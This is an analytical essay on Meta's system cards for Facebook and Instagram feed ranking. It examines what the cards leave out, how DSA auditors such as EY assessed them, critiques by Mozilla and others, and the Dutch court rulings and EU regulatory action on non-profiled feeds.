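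The cards also do not give the formula that combines the predictions. The example assumes a weighted sum, as in the formula for Explore and in the description of the 2026 feed by Chen and colleagues. An earlier Instagram formula, in Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020), instead multiplied the predictions together and used the weights as exponents. With both weights at 1, post A would score 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0010 and post B would score 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012, so B would rank above A without any change in the weights.

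Meta may also have no single list of weights to publish. According to its *How machine learning powers Facebook’s News Feed ranking algorithm* (2021), the weights in the formula can differ by post, by viewer and over time, because some people express themselves more through likes and others through comments. This variation makes full disclosure harder, but Meta could still publish typical values or ranges. It also gives users another reason to want to know how the system treats them in particular.

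Error rates are missing too, although Meta has them. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how Instagram monitors more than 1,000 models with two measures. The first, calibration, is the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate. If a model predicts that users will click on 4% of posts and they click on 5%, its calibration is 0.8. Perfect calibration is 1. The second, normalised entropy, measures how well a model separates posts that people act on from posts they ignore. It is the model's average error divided by the error from always guessing the overall average. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the model is no better than that guess. If either measure leaves its healthy range for any of a model's predictions, the monitoring system classes the whole model as unstable.

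Before Meta introduced this monitoring, problems with the quality of predictions "went unnoticed", and teams have since found faults they had not known about. Users could not have noticed them either. Meta could add a line to each card on how often its main models were stable over the past quarter, which researchers would read even though most readers would ignore it.

Neither measure would show whether a system serves some people worse than others. A model can be well calibrated on average while overestimating one group's interest in a topic and underestimating another's. Meta wrote in 2022 that the outside experts it consulted when planning the first system card had stressed the impact on "groups of people who use a given AI-powered product". Instagram's Equity team launched the prototype. None of the feed cards from 2025 and 2026 includes a result for any group of users, or a link to a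 model card that might contain one.

The cards also don't explain how Meta combines connected and suggested content, which have separate cards for both Facebook and Instagram. The index page describes Facebook Feed as a "balanced combination" of the two, plus ads and other items, but gives no proportions and no rule for setting them. Mark Zuckerberg has given investors and the public rough figures. *Meta is lifting the curtain on Facebook and Instagram’s elusive recommendation algorithms* (Robison, 2023) reports that on a 2023 earnings call he put the recommended share of Facebook and Instagram feeds at over 20%. By April 2024 it was 50% of what people see on Instagram, according to Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in Instagram*. The later figure may include parts of the app other than the feed, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the share of posts from strangers is easy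 to understand, and it has probably changed many users' feeds more than any signal on the cards.

Finally, each card has a date and a warning that models and signals "change frequently", but Meta does not provide a log of what changed since the last version. A short note whenever a listed prediction, rule or control changes would be enough, since Meta launches more than ten Instagram models a week and a complete log would be of little use. Such a note would have shown readers whether Meta had ended the fact-checking step or only removed it from the text. In November 2026 Meta's *System cards* page still listed the 2022 prototype, which included fact-checkers, along with a link to the newer cards.

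## How researchers, auditors, courts and regulators judged the cards

Meta published its first system cards voluntarily, but since August 2023 the Digital Services Act has required it to explain how Facebook and Instagram rank content for users in the European Union. Article 27 requires all online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language", including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also tell users how they can change those parameters. If a platform offers several versions of a recommender system, users must be able to switch between them at any time through a "directly and easily accessible" control. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling,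 such as a chronological feed.

Article 27 does not mention weights, so a platform could presumably describe the relative importance of its criteria in words. But it can hardly explain why some criteria matter more than others without revealing which ones do. Meta's longer page on Facebook does better by this standard than the Instagram Feed card, because it at least sorts the predictions into ranked groups.

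The law also leaves key terms undefined, and platforms have interpreted them differently. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) reports that TikTok took "main parameters" to mean "broad categories of signals", while Snap took the term to mean the "primary factors determining output". A vague card could meet TikTok's definition but fail a stricter one. Chapman, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, wants a definition that specifies what platforms must disclose about input data, values and weights.

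### Are the cards informative?

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, published a detailed critique about a month after the 22 cards came out. It objected that Meta acknowledged trade-offs in ranking without explaining how it settled them. For example, Meta called Facebook Feed a "balanced combination" of the outputs of two AI systems but did not explain what "balanced" meant. Meta also wrote that it considers both people's known interests and opportunities for discovery, without indicating how much each counts. Mozilla thought this mattered because what earns Meta money may conflict with the public interest. It asked Meta to explain how it decides what share of a feed comes from a user's connections, and which experiments and metrics it relies on. Meta does not provide this information in its 2026 Instagram Feed card.

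Mozilla also noticed that the meaning of "valuable" shifts. Meta wrote that its models predict which content people will find "most relevant and valuable", but elsewhere it described this as the content people are "most likely to engage with". The two can differ, since people also comment on posts that infuriate them. The 2026 card is more informative because it shows that Meta infers enjoyment from likes, comments and reshares, but it doesn't show how accurate that inference is.

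Some of the criticism was based on Meta's own standard. Procope and colleagues had called for a walkthrough with a real input in their technical paper, and Mozilla concluded that the 22 cards did not provide one. The 2026 card still falls short because its four steps describe the general process, not what happens to a particular post.

Mozilla's broadest objection was that Meta had written one set of information for "everyone". Ordinary users had to piece it together from many web pages, some with phrases like "graph neural networks, few-shot learning". An auditor would need far more about security and model performance. Regulators would still need the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and a journalist could not learn from the material whether the system rewards extreme or false posts. Mozilla thought it highly likely that information this hard to use was an attempt at "transparency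 washing", or creating an illusion of transparency.

The evidence does not fully support that last charge. Meta's stated wish to avoid too much technical detail could also explain the cards' weaknesses. Mozilla partly shared that concern, writing that length does not make information meaningful and that users need something concise. It proposed putting a short explanation for users in one place, giving auditors and watchdogs separate information or technical access, and testing whether users understand the result. Meta has partly done this with its longer page on Facebook.

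Gizmodo was much more favourable in 2023 and called the cards "some of the best insight to date" into how Meta's models work. It suggested that comparing the cards can help people understand why one part of an app feels different from another. For example, the Instagram and Facebook feeds used slightly different ways to predict that someone would pass over a post. Gizmodo's verdict is compatible with much of Mozilla's, because Gizmodo compared the cards with the little that Meta had disclosed before, while Mozilla compared them with the new law and Meta's own paper.

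### Are they accurate?

Readers can catch some errors themselves, such as the 2026 Instagram Feed card listing outcomes as signals, but they would need access to the system to check most of a card. Independent auditors have that access because Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an audit every year and give the auditor all relevant data.

Meta hired Ernst & Young (EY), whose first audits of Facebook and Instagram covered 29 August 2023 to 30 June 2024. Meta reported in its summary of the results that EY had reached conclusions on 54 sub-articles of the law and found Meta fully compliant with over 90% of them. EY made five "except for" findings, which means that Meta had to make adjustments, and none of outright non-compliance. EY reached no conclusion on another 14 sub-articles because the European Commission was investigating them. If each of the five exceptions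 concerned a different sub-article, EY found full compliance with 49 of the 68 sub-articles, or 72%.

EY seems to have passed Facebook on its Article 27 duty to explain the main parameters. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists the 14 sub-articles that EY left open for Facebook, and none of them is in Article 27. The five exceptions did not concern that article either. Three were about gaps in Meta's transparency reports, one was about its ad library, and one was about Facebook Dating, which had not let users opt out of recommendations based on their activity.

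How much we can conclude from this about the cards' accuracy depends on what EY checked. The table below shows how auditors in the first round tested a related matter, whether users' choices change what a recommender system shows them. It draws on Chapman and, for TikTok, on *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026).

| Platform | Auditor | Check of whether users' choices change the recommendations |
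|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Looked at the system card and "sample changes" |
| Pinterest | EY | Examined code and documentation to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Checked whether Snap had tested and approved a sample of systems under its own policies |
| YouTube | EY | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence to cover the whole audit period |
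| X | FTI Consulting | Planned tests but could not carry them out for lack of audit resources |

Chapman describes the Facebook audit as apparently "desk-based". EY used the system card as evidence, so the audit does little to establish whether the card itself is accurate. EY did more at YouTube, where, according to Holznagel, it inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and determined that the main parameters matched what YouTube had published. System cards need this kind of check, and the YouTube audit shows that it is feasible.

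A second weakness is that EY largely let Meta define what compliance meant. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation" by EY and left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or called one of Meta's definitions insufficient. A card could therefore pass if Meta considered it plain and complete enough.

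EY has a partial defence, because the Commission's rules for these audits require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel accepts that the rules are ambiguous but argues that they can only mean that auditors should use compatible metrics, because auditors must assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. That seems right, and auditors have alternatives. FTI Consulting applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions, and an auditor could do the same with a system card.

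In its YouTube report, EY also declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", on the grounds that algorithms may not always work as intended and can contain biases. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits and calls this a "white flag". The disclaimer may partly reflect accountants' usual reluctance to vouch for everything a complex system does, and EY did still reach conclusions on individual duties. But system cards describe how algorithms operate, so the disclaimer excludes much of what a reader would want an auditor to confirm.

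Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, including how the auditors handled users' options under Articles 27(3) and 38. They found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical in methods and conclusions, although the two platforms differ in their users and how people engage with them. They also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. That gives auditors little incentive to be candid. The study used only the public versions of the reports, but the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

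The problem extends beyond Meta. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) reviewed all 19 first-round audits, nine of them by EY, and found that most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. The auditors still found material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. Many of these disclosures are counts, such as how many posts a platform removed and why, which an auditor can compare with internal records. A system card without weights or error rates contains far fewer claims that an auditor could disprove.

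According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the second round of audits, published in late 2025, because of the number of Commission investigations. Auditors gave none of the 23 services in the analysis a negative opinion on recommender systems, whereas a year earlier 13% to 25% of opinions were negative, depending on the provision. On Article 27(2), which requires platforms to give the reasons for the relative importance of their parameters, 75% of opinions were positive and 25% were positive with comments. Yet KPMG writes that many platforms still provide too little detail on how they weight and prioritise their parameters, so platforms can evidently pass without explaining this well. KPMG does not give separate Article 27 results for Meta, and it is not disinterested, since it audits some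 of the platforms itself.

An outsider can also test an explanation without access to the code, by comparing it with the history of an account they know. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok in which researchers set up accounts that had never commented. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with "You commented on similar videos".

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors use such simulated accounts more widely. To test an Instagram card, auditors could run two groups of accounts that behave alike except that one group always turns on the sound of videos. If the feeds did not diverge over several weeks, the card would have listed a signal with no noticeable effect. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, that each platform needs its own software, and that other researchers often cannot replicate the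 results. It would also be hard to work out the weights this way, because one action can affect many predictions at once.

### Can users act on them?

Mozilla doubted in 2023 that the customisation options on the cards achieved much. Most were actions such as liking a post or unfollowing an account. In its earlier research on YouTube, Mozilla had found that such feedback counted for less than other inputs. This does not prove the same of Instagram, but Mozilla sensibly concluded from it that platforms should let independent parties verify whether their controls work.

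Courts and regulators have concentrated on a stronger control, the non-profiled feed. Their proceedings concern the controls and the feeds' design, and none depends on the wording of a system card.

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator that Meta did not let people make a non-profiled feed their default. Bits of Freedom later sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure because of the Dutch elections that October. On 2 October 2025 the court ruled largely in its favour. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. According to Golunova's (2025) summary of the ruling for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court considered this a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits,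 because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. The court also found that the option was not directly and easily accessible in several places, including Instagram's Android home page and the Reels sections of both platforms.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

EY had reached a different view of the same controls in its first audits, where it "ascertained" that users could select their preferred option at any time and that the control was directly and easily accessible. The interfaces may have changed before the ruling, but Holznagel points out that campaigners had criticised the "non-sticky" option and that EY did not mention it as a problem. Holznagel attributes the omission to EY's failure to work out what Article 38 requires. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 sub-articles, including Article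 25(1), which bans manipulative design.

Meta argued in court that any measures should apply only until the elections, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, infers that the company did not intend to comply. The two arguments are weak evidence for this, since a defendant might offer them as alternatives. Meta did introduce the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline. Around 4% of users could not see them until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

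Meta also appealed, but the day before the hearing it dropped all its objections except procedural ones, chiefly that the case had not been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. If Meta wins, Dutch users may again get the same feed as people elsewhere in the EU.

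According to Fabbri, Meta maintains that the Commission and European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound because private parties can also enforce the DSA. Meta has a practical point, since users in different countries now have different controls under the same law. But the Commission has not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) that would settle which controls all users should get.

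The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán opened two formal investigations into Meta on 5 May 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). It will examine whether people can easily select and change their recommender system, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from a feed not based on profiling, contrary to Article 25(1). If it finds a violation, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover.

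Even a permanent and prominent option will help only those who use it, and it is unclear how many would. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch to a non-profiled feed or otherwise adjust their recommendations.

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems" pose to users' physical and mental well-being, and that Meta's existing measures did not effectively reduce those risks (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, Meta will have to change more than its explanations, because users who understand why a feed is hard to put down can still struggle to stop using it.
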